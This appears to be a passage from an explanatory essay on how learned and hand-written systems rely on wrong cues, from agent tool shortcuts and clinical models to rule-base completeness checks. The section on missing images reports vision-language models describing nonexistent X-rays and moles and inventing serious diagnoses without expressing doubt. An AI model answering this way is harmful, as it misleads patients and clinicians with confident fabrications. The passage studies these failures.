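A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, but the same overconfidence then appears at larger inputs. Dividing 2x by 10 gives 0.2x, which reaches the same confidence at x = 100 as the original did at x = 10. Learning from examples does not always cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to particular training examples, become less confident with distance until they are nearly undecided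 between the classes.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum, or to a language model's text, because the words come from a fixed vocabulary and a sentence cannot be scaled up like a number. For images, Hein and colleagues therefore relied on experiments. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9 percent confident about it, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. On four standard image collections, between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the resulting pictures still got a confidence above 95 percent.

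Those pictures are artificial, and the results on real photographs are less extreme. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, such as cars and cats, had an average confidence of 95 percent on its own test images and 80 percent on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of its categories. A network with no basis for choosing among ten categories would report about 10 percent. The drop to 80 percent carries some information, but that figure is still high enough to pass for an ordinary answer.

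Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give low confidence on noise. One network's confidence on images of house numbers fell from 80 to 26 percent, with no loss of accuracy on its own task, but its confidence on images of 100 other kinds of object was still 76 percent. The training worked best on images least like those the network had learned from, which a user could most easily recognise as unsuitable anyway.

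### Shortcuts in language models and agents

Most of the examples so far involve image classifiers from before 2023. Researchers have since found shortcuts in language models, including ones that act as agents.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a misleading cue to an agent's training data. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries different actions and is rewarded when its final answer is right. The training set had 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for running code. In one version, every factual question but no mathematics problem began with a label that looked like a reference to a web index. The label had no bearing on whether the agent needed to search.

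The researchers then attached the label to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of the labelled problems and 0.9 percent of the same problems without the label. An agent trained without labels searched on 1.5 percent of the labelled problems. The searches barely lowered accuracy, which was 83.0 percent with the label and 84.4 percent without it, so a developer who graded only final answers would have missed the shortcut.

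This experiment resembles the underspecified version of the pneumonia example. During training, "factual question" and "labelled question" described the same 500 items, so relying on either description would have earned the same rewards.

Attaching code-like labels to the mathematics problems had little effect on how often the agent ran code for factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because a cue becomes tied to a tool only once the agent can use the tool well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. The meaning of the label mattered too, since code-like labels on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. If they are right about competence, better agents will be more prone to this kind of shortcut, but the evidence covers only one tool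 that the agent learned to use and one that it did not.

The remedy was to base the reward on each decision to call a tool as well as on the result. A separate language model judged whether each call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. Searches on labelled GSM8K problems fell to 0.2 percent, and accuracy rose to 92.8 percent.

Memory can also make an agent both more accurate and more dependent on wrong cues. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested agents that store and retrieve records of past tasks. On simulated household chores, one memory system raised the accuracy of an agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B from 51.9 to 76.3 percent. On tasks designed to contain a misleading association with an unrecorded cause, the rate of reasoning that relied on the association rose from 7.3 to 61.8 percent. The system retrieved records by how closely they matched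 the current task, and a misleading record can match as closely as a useful one.

A sentence's grammar can also be a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models link grammatical patterns with topics. They further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available model, on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact always had its own grammatical pattern. For instance, facts about which country a place is in had one pattern, and facts about artistic genre had another.

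The largest version completed 94 percent of the facts correctly in the pattern it had trained on, but 40 percent when the same facts came in a pattern from another subject. The smallest version, with a thirteenth as many parameters, had a similar drop, from 93 to 42 percent. The largest version did handle rewordings within the same subject better, with 84 percent accuracy compared with 53 percent for the smallest. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the grammar, the largest version still gave the original answer 93 percent of the time.

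In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "France" to the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But when questions had random words in the right grammatical slots, the models gave the original answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time, so grammar alone was usually not enough to produce that answer.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained. When they substituted synonyms in a task of judging the mood of short messages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69 percent with familiar sentence patterns to 36 percent with unfamiliar ones. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so the researchers counted patterns as familiar if GPT-4o answered them correctly in their original wording. Any model that gives inconsistent answers would show some drop on a test built that way. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which work through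 intermediate steps before they answer.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Current reasoning models regularly score above 90 percent on these questions. Each question describes which factors influence which others, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. When the researchers removed the background and the description of the influences, which formal causal reasoning requires, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

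The generator had left patterns in its questions. A model could answer many of them by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contained "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a much simpler kind of learned model, reached 87 percent using only surface features of the text. On CounterBench, a similar set of questions from other researchers, all the frontier models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, about chance.

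Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models had probably met CLadder's questions in training and learned its patterns. This is plausible but not certain, since a statistician given only the two probabilities might well compare them too, assuming no other factors were involved. Also, the random forest trained on CLadder's surface patterns scored 79.1 percent on CounterBench, so if the frontier models learned anything from CLadder, it was evidently something other than those patterns.

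Some of these failures depend on a single word. Clarke and colleagues found a question that GPT-5.2 always answered correctly until they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, found a similar weakness when they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They changed only one word giving the patient's gender, which had no bearing on the right answer because the rest of the evidence settled it. The model's answer changed in between 9.7 and 53.5 percent of cases, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for high blood pressure. A doctor who saw only one of the two answers would have no reason to suspect that changing the patient's stated gender would reverse it.

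### Answers about images that are not there

Asking a model about a missing image is a good way to test whether it declines when it should, because the right response is beyond dispute. Images also go missing in real use, when uploads fail or files get mixed up.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each had five options, so random guessing would get about 20 percent right. GPT-5 scored 66.3 percent with the pictures and 37.7 percent without them. Without the pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored about the same as GPT-5, while GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4 percent because it usually declined to answer.

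GPT-5's score without pictures came partly from cues in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, that score fell to exactly 20 percent, the rate expected from random guessing. With pictures, the same change raised its score to 90.9 percent, as one would expect when the wrong options become easier to rule out.

Every prompt told the models to give only the number and text of an option, which discouraged them from pointing out that the picture was missing. The scoring also favored guessing. A refusal received no points and a random guess received a fifth of a point on average, so GPT-4o, the most careful model, scored far below a random guesser. A developer who tuned a model to do well on such a test would be training it to answer even when the picture is missing.

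Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the restriction on how models could reply. They wrote 200 open-ended questions about pictures in 20 fields, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, and sent them to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models without any picture or further instructions. On average, the models described details of the nonexistent pictures more than 60 percent of the time, without expressing doubt. Adding the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use raised the rate for most models to between 90 and 100 percent.

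The invented findings leaned towards serious illness. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. Normal results and refusals were among the most common replies, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered them. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could get a confident report of skin cancer.

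When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six standard tests of visual understanding, four frontier models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. It beat every frontier model on new questions from the same test, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Like the classifier that used only the hospital tag, it did extremely well on held-out data without using the evidence.

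Newer models are not consistently better at noticing a missing image. GPT-4o usually declined to answer the medical questions and GPT-5 did not, and Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes invented more than its predecessors. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which tested 14 models on missing, blank and irrelevant images, reports that models treated the image as real evidence in between 57.3 and 75.0 percent of responses. Within a model family, larger models seem to do better. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 45.0, 38.6 and 28.1 percent for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, from smallest to largest. The frontier models in Asadi and colleagues' experiments all date from 2025, so their successors may do better or worse.

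### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace the fault to the quantity that training minimises, called the loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answers. They compare the best model that uses the image with the best model that makes no use of it, and prove that the difference in loss is

L(without image) − L(with image) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question nearly gives the answer away, this quantity is close to zero, and training barely favors a model that uses the image. More data of the same kind cannot change that. Across the study's ten question sets, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image 46.1 percent of the time.

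Ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on how a model responds to them. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still describe an X-ray it was never given.

To fix this, they added such cases to the training data. The main step paired each question separately with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field, and a wrong one from a different field. The model was trained to refuse to answer with any of the last three. The table gives the results for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model, averaged over four training runs that differed only in the random seed.

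| Image shown with the question | Response measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unsupported answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different field | Unsupported answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field | Unsupported answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The absolute rates of unsupported answers are probably too high, because the automatic judge flagged more responses than human reviewers did. The ranking is more reliable. The training worked least well on the inputs that most resembled proper ones, as in Hein and colleagues' experiment with noise. In a hospital, a chest X-ray from the wrong patient is a much more likely mistake than a blank picture, and much harder for a doctor to notice.

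The rate of unsupported answers depended heavily on which examples the researchers included in training. Further training only on properly matched questions and images raised it from 44.7 to 96.4 percent. Adding blank images cut the rate for blank images to zero, but the model still gave unsupported answers for 91.6 percent of wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77.3 percent. Someone has to think of each kind of bad input, just as the pump monitor handled planned shutdowns properly only after someone had thought of them. A learned model can, however, generalize somewhat beyond its examples. Training on wrong images from the same field cut unsupported answers for images from different fields to 5 percent.

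Needless refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 percent of valid images across the four runs, although the training data and settings were the same. This is another example of underspecification, here affecting how willing the model is to answer. Developers can adjust the balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2 to 10.0 percent of valid images but raised unsupported answers from 6.0 to 10.3 percent of invalid ones.

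## The same wrong association in readable and unreadable models

A system is readable if a person can inspect and edit the whole basis for its answers. This is separate from whether its knowledge came from people or data. Some hand-coded systems are readable and others are not, and the same is true of learned systems. In claims 1 and 3, "hand-coded" is used as if it meant "readable", and "learned" as if it meant "unreadable".

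| | Readable | Hard or impossible to read |
|---|---|---|
| People supplied the knowledge | The pump monitor with its two rules | The Arkansas home-care formula, which senior officials could not explain |
| Data supplied the knowledge | A rule about asthma that a program derived from patient records | A neural network trained on the same records |

People usually compare a system like the pump monitor with one like the neural network, but those differ in both properties. The two systems in the bottom row learned from the same patients, so comparing them makes it easier to see the effect of readability alone.

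### A rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was for hospitals to admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

The researchers compared their models by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a model gives risks of 60 and 30 percent to two patients who died, and 40, 20 and 10 percent to three who survived. The patient who died has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

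On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86. Logistic regression, the weighted-sum method used in the toy tiger classifier, reached 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression because they judged the networks too risky for real patients.

Their reason came from another of the models, a program that derived if-then rules from the records. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read its rules. One night it produced this one:

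HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

The rule means that a pneumonia patient with a history of asthma is less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers took the rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The care reduced their death rate to below other pneumonia patients' rate.

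The association between asthma and low risk was accurate for past patients. But if a hospital had relied on it to send asthmatics home, they would have lost the care that kept their risk low, and the association would no longer have held. As with the hospital tag, testing on held-out patients could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care.

Caruana and colleagues inferred from the rule that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the pattern too. They knew they could fix only the asthma problem in a network by retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabeling every asthmatic as a death, although relabeling would confuse receiving care with dying. They rejected the networks because they had no way to list the other faults. For example, pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment, and a network may have learned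 that pregnancy lowers risk.

Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but in that model someone could find the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

On that dataset, logistic regression put nine more pairs of patients in every hundred in the wrong order of risk than the neural network did. A hospital relying on it might have sent home some people whom the network would have flagged. But some of the network's advantage may have come from patterns like the asthma one, which improve the score on past patients but endanger future ones. AUC doesn't distinguish these patterns from useful ones, so we don't know how much useful accuracy the team gave up by choosing logistic regression.

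### Reading and editing the 2015 model

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a type of model that is both learned and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from some pairs of features:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The constant b sets the average risk. Training produces each function f₁, f₂ and so on as a graph, so a reader can look up how much risk the model adds at age 70 or at a temperature of 40 °C. The contribution of each pair of inputs is shown as a coloured map. The model only adds these terms together, so the graphs and maps show its whole basis for an answer.

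The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent died, with 46 features per patient. After training on 9,847 patients, the model had 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features. On the remaining 4,352 patients it reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are much harder to read. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce accuracy on this dataset, where the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. This may not hold for other kinds of data. In *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana notes that these models work best on features designed by people, and less well than deep networks on images or speech.

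The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its asthma graph showed this. An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. For example, if a patient's other terms give log-odds of −2.2, a 10 percent risk of death, and the asthma term subtracts 0.5, the total is −2.7, a 6 percent risk. Setting the term to zero returns the predicted risk to 10 percent, and changing it to +0.5 gives 15 percent.

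A person would have to supply that +0.5, because the records contain hardly any asthmatics who went without prompt treatment, and no hospital could ethically withhold treatment to find the right value. After the edit, the learned model would contain a hand-written rule, with the same risk of error as any other rule based on expert judgment.

The graphs also showed faults that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, the cause is earlier and more aggressive care. The old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so a team that used its rules to correct the neural network would have fixed the asthma association and left the chest pain one in place. A readable model's associations are therefore only hints about what another model learned from the same data.

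The pneumonia case undermines the division in Claim 1 between gaps and wrong cues. None of the 46 features recorded the treatment that followed admission, and this gap made asthma a wrong cue.

### The knowledge a reader needs

Most people would question the asthma rule, but other terms in the 2015 model are harder to judge. For example, risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump might also be a chance pattern in the data. The graph does not show which explanation is right, or whether either jump should be removed.

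This is a serious limit on Claim 3. A reader recognises a fault when it conflicts with something they already believe, so a wrong term that agrees with medical opinion will usually go unnoticed. A reader can also mistake a surprising but true term for a fault and change it. Caruana answers that people don't have to know in advance what to look for, because the model will surprise them. That is an advantage over testing a network for one suspected fault at a time, but whether a term surprises readers still depends on what they already believe.

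The reader must also know what the model is for. The asthma term is dangerous when the model is used to decide whom to admit, but Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for patients' care would want it left alone, because asthmatics who receive the usual treatment do die less often.

A readable model can also be too large to check in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, that used 3,956 features to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their paper discusses the six largest terms for each of three patients. They accept that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model that large, and suggest sorting terms by importance. This works well for a single patient, since only a small share of the terms usually matters, but someone looking for unknown faults across all patients would still have thousands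 of terms to check.

A fault can remain even after the reader finds it and tries to remove it, because other features may carry the same association. Wheezing, one of the 46 features, is an example. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 200 of them with asthma. Because of intensive care, 5 percent of the asthmatics die, compared with 10 percent of the others. Wheezing itself doesn't affect the risk of death, but 160 of the asthmatics wheeze and only 40 of the other patients do.

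| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheezing | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| No wheezing | 800 | 78 | 9.75% |

A model trained on both asthma and wheezing assigns the whole difference to asthma. If a developer deletes asthma from the data and trains again, the model learns that wheezing lowers risk, and most asthmatics still get a risk score that is too low. The developer has also removed the label that would have made the error obvious. Caruana therefore recommends training with the suspect feature and editing its term afterwards.

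That advice works less well when training has already split the effect between several terms. In the pneumonia model, asthma can have its own graph and also appear in a pair with another feature. The same total effect can be split in many ways, just as 10x equals 5x + 5x or 100x − 90x. Caruana warns that an edit may only move an effect from one term to another, so the editor has to check the predictions as well as the graph.

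### Expert rules that omit their reasons

Readers of hand-written rules have a similar difficulty, because a rule seldom includes its justification. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) studied MYCIN's rules while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach them to medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but neither effect appears in the rule. Clancey concluded that the justifications for MYCIN's rules "lie outside of the rule base".

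Knowing the reason for a rule matters in unusual cases. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can stain their teeth. If a seven-year-old has a fatal infection and tetracycline is the only drug available, a doctor who knows this reason will prescribe it, but someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it risks stained teeth or the child's death.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. The rules could still be right, because experts skip steps that stay the same from one patient to the next, and a rule can be sound even if its explanation is wrong. For example, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Research discredited that explanation, but the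 sign remained useful. By contrast, doctors explained the asthma rule convincingly, and their explanation showed that nobody should use the rule for admissions.

Some of the conditions in MYCIN's rules look medical but are not. One rule applies only if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Clancey explains the age condition as a social assumption that minors are not alcoholics, which keeps the program from asking whether a child is one. As a result, the rule never applies to a 16-year-old alcoholic, and a reader who thought the condition was medical would not see this as an omission.

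MYCIN, the best-known example of a transparent system, was harder to read as a whole than rule by rule. The order of conditions within a rule could control which questions the program asked, and some rules existed mainly to control when others ran. Every rule had the same if-then form, which hid these different functions. People other than its original authors found the rule set difficult to understand and modify.

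### The race coefficient in kidney formulas

For two decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula in which one term was easy for anyone to read but had a doubtful basis. Kidney function is usually expressed as the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring GFR directly requires infusing a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product mainly from muscle.

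*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces how race came to be used in estimating kidney function. In 1999, researchers fitted an equation to 1,070 patients and tested it on another 558. Black patients in the study had higher creatinine than white patients with the same measured glomerular filtration rate (GFR), age and sex, and the fitting procedure kept race as a predictor. The formula multiplied a Black patient's estimated GFR by 1.21. A 2009 replacement, fitted to larger samples, reduced the factor to 1.159.

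Like the asthma rule, the coefficient came from data, and people then adopted it as a rule of practice. Unlike the asthma rule, it came with an explanation that few readers questioned. The 1999 paper cited evidence that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies used convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle mass. Study staff had also assigned race by looking at skin colour.

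They add that formulas with the coefficient did poorly in several African countries and substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent living in Europe. If the coefficient reflected a biological constant, it should have worked better in these populations. If race instead stood in for something researchers had not measured, such as diet, one would expect the association to hold where they fitted it and fail elsewhere.

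The coefficient could change treatment. A patient whose estimate would be 18 without it gets 20.9 with it, and in the US patients can become eligible for a transplant when their estimate falls to about 20. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a study of Black patients with chronic kidney disease, found that their estimates fell below 20 a median of 1.9 years earlier without the coefficient. In that analysis, estimates without the coefficient were also closer to measured GFR. An earlier study of the cohort had found the opposite, so the dispute was about accuracy as well as fairness.

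In 2021 a joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended removing race from the estimation of kidney function. It had considered 26 approaches over ten months, according to the American Society of Nephrology (2021), one of the two. The task force's report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, favoured an equation that researchers had refitted without race. The report argued that the equation drew on a diverse sample, that any harm would not fall disproportionately on one group, and that every laboratory could adopt it immediately.

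In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that the task force removed a valid correction. Williams says the older formulas led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, which is a reasonable meaning of equal treatment. Williams also cites a projection that the new formula would remove a chronic kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults.

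That projection follows from how the task force's preferred equation removes race. Deleting the coefficient from the 2009 formula would have underestimated GFR in Black patients by a median of 7.1 units. Refitting the equation without race spreads the error across both groups. The new equation underestimates GFR by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in everyone else, so some people near the threshold appear healthier than before. As in the wheezing example, training without a variable changed the results for people the deleted term had never directly affected.

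A better measurement may help more than either formula. The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, whose level depends less on muscle. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled tests of equations that use both substances and found an average error of 1.8 units, in the same direction, for both Black and non-Black participants. The figure for Black participants is very uncertain, and some of the equations still included race.

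Because the model was readable, critics could identify the exact number they objected to and calculate its effect on any patient, but readability did not lead them to do so any earlier. The coefficient remained visible and in place for over 20 years, partly because the muscle explanation made it unsurprising to readers.

### The 2018 Uber test-car death

Many systems combine learned parts with written rules, and a fault can depend on both. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had interpreted her.

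One part of the software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The investigators do not describe how it had learned to do this, but they note that self-driving systems rely on machine learning and that developers should expect errors. Another part predicted where the object would go, using design rules that a person could state in a few lines:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally has the goal of continuing along that lane.
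- An object labelled "other" stays where it is.
- A pedestrian away from a crossing has no assigned goal.
- When an object's label changes, the system discards the record of its earlier positions.

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at 44 mph. It never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
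| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases because they worried about false alarms. When that second ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the permitted braking limit, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual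 slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

Until then, the software had reported no fault and given no warning to the woman behind the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency. She had been looking down at her phone. The software was only part of the explanation for the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

Uber's path rules did not cover jaywalkers, even though people at the company knew about the danger. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered the risk. The omission was therefore not the kind of unconscious oversight by an expert that Mitchell describes.

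After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation itself, and it included other changes, so it does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

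Someone reading the original path rules could have noticed that they assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crossings. That reader might reasonably have judged the gap tolerable, because the system could still predict such a person's path from their observed movement as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian. The danger came from labels that changed several times in a few seconds, and the written rules contained nothing to suggest that this would happen.

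## Checking a rule base for missing rules

Someone reading a rule base such as Uber's path rules has to imagine any rules that are missing. In a completeness check, a program lists the combinations of conditions that could arise and searches for any that no rule covers. Claim 3 looks strongest here. The same search on a learned classifier would find nothing, because the classifier's formula covers every input.

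### The ONCOCIN dose table

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatment programmes. A written protocol for each programme specified which drugs to give, when to give them and how to change the doses. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while its builders were still writing them. ONCOCIN didn't use certainty factors as MYCIN did. Every fact had one definite value, so the checker could set out the possible cases in a table:

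1. It groups the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination.
2. It collects every condition that any rule in the group mentions.
3. It lists every combination of values for those conditions, with the conclusion of each matching rule.
4. It marks the combinations that no rule matches, and those where two rules of equal standing conflict or repeat each other.

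In the paper's example, a builder has added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether the changes caused any errors. The rules set the dose of cytoxan in the drug combination CVP. They use three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, which cycle of chemotherapy this is, and how many cycles have passed since significant radiation. The last two are whole numbers, but the rules use only the value 1, so the checker groups all other values together. Three conditions with two values each give eight combinations.

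| Combination | Blood counts call for a lower dose | First chemotherapy cycle | First cycle since radiation | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | Yes | Yes | 80, and default rule 76 | Covered |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67, same dose | Redundant |
| C3 | No | Yes | No | Default rule 76 only | Covered |
| C4 | Yes | Yes | No | None | Missing |
| C5 | No | No | Yes | 82, and default rule 76 | Covered |
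| C6 | Yes | No | Yes | 600 and 69, different doses | Conflict |
| C7 | No | No | No | Default rule 76 only | Covered |
| C8 | Yes | No | No | None | Missing |

C4 and C8 both describe patients who need a lower dose because of their blood counts and who have not recently had radiation. Such patients are not unusual, since chemotherapy commonly lowers blood counts. For C4 the checker printed a draft rule in English, with the three conditions filled in and the dose left blank. An oncologist then had to supply the dose or explain why the case needed no rule.

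The conflict in C6 could have done harm without anyone noticing. Rule 69 reduces the dose because of the blood counts and rule 600 does not. ONCOCIN stopped as soon as one rule set the dose, so the patient's dose would have depended on which rule the engine tried first.

The book version of the paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, reports that regular runs of the checker found rules the oncology expert had overlooked. It doesn't report how many, so it is hard to judge how much the checker contributed. The builders and the oncologists also found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. This supports Claim 3, at least for a single dose. C8 is obvious in a table of eight rows, but few people would find it by reading seven separate rules.

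### A billion rows and the pregnant man

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows, so thirty conditions give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824 rows. An expert who checked one row per second would need 34 years to check them all.

ONCOCIN's checker kept its tables small by grouping the rules. If thirty conditions fall into ten groups of three, the ten tables have 80 rows in total. But each table has columns only for the conditions that its group's rules mention. If kidney function also matters to the cytoxan dose but no rule mentions it, the table has no column for it, and all eight rows can be complete despite the omission. A builder could add a column for every fact in the patient's record, but that would bring the table back to a billion rows.

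A full table also contains rows that no patient could match, such as Suwa and colleagues' examples of pregnant males and alcoholic infants. Their checker proposed rules for such cases, and they planned to let experts tell it which combinations were impossible. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) makes this a standard part of checking. Experts declare sets of facts "impermissible", and the checker skips any combination that contains one of these sets. The experts don't have to list every impermissible set in advance, because an absurd proposal from the checker will often remind them of one they left out.

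A wrong declaration, however, hides a real case. Excluding alcoholic infants does no harm, but a builder who declared MYCIN's assumption about minors and alcohol to a checker would remove 16-year-old alcoholics from the table before anyone had considered how to treat them. Even a pregnant male can appear in a hospital's records, because a clerk entered the wrong sex or because the patient is a transgender man.

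False alarms occasionally helped. One meaningless proposal from ONCOCIN's checker led to a discussion in which the builders realised that several separate yes-or-no facts were really alternative values of a single fact.

### Missing rules in delivered systems

The ONCOCIN tables cover one step of reasoning at a time. Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, give a definition that covers whole chains of rules. A goal is a conclusion that the system can report to its user. A permissible input is a set of facts that contains no declared impossibility. A rule base R has a missing rule if there is a permissible input E for which

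{G : R and E together imply G} = ∅

where G stands for any goal and ∅ is the empty set. In words, somebody could enter these facts and get no answer.

Under the pump monitor's original two rules, the half-blocked inlet fits this definition. So does a healthy pump, for which no report is needed.

To find every such input, a checker has to follow each chain of rules from the goals back to the facts a user can enter. Preece and Shinghal put the number of paths at bᵈ, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With four conditions per rule, chains of three rules give 64 paths and chains of ten give more than a million. The systems they studied had short chains, so the amount of computation never came near the worst case. Checking could still take a long time. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that another tool,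 which traced chains to look for contradictions and redundant rules, needed ten hours of processor time for 570 rules.

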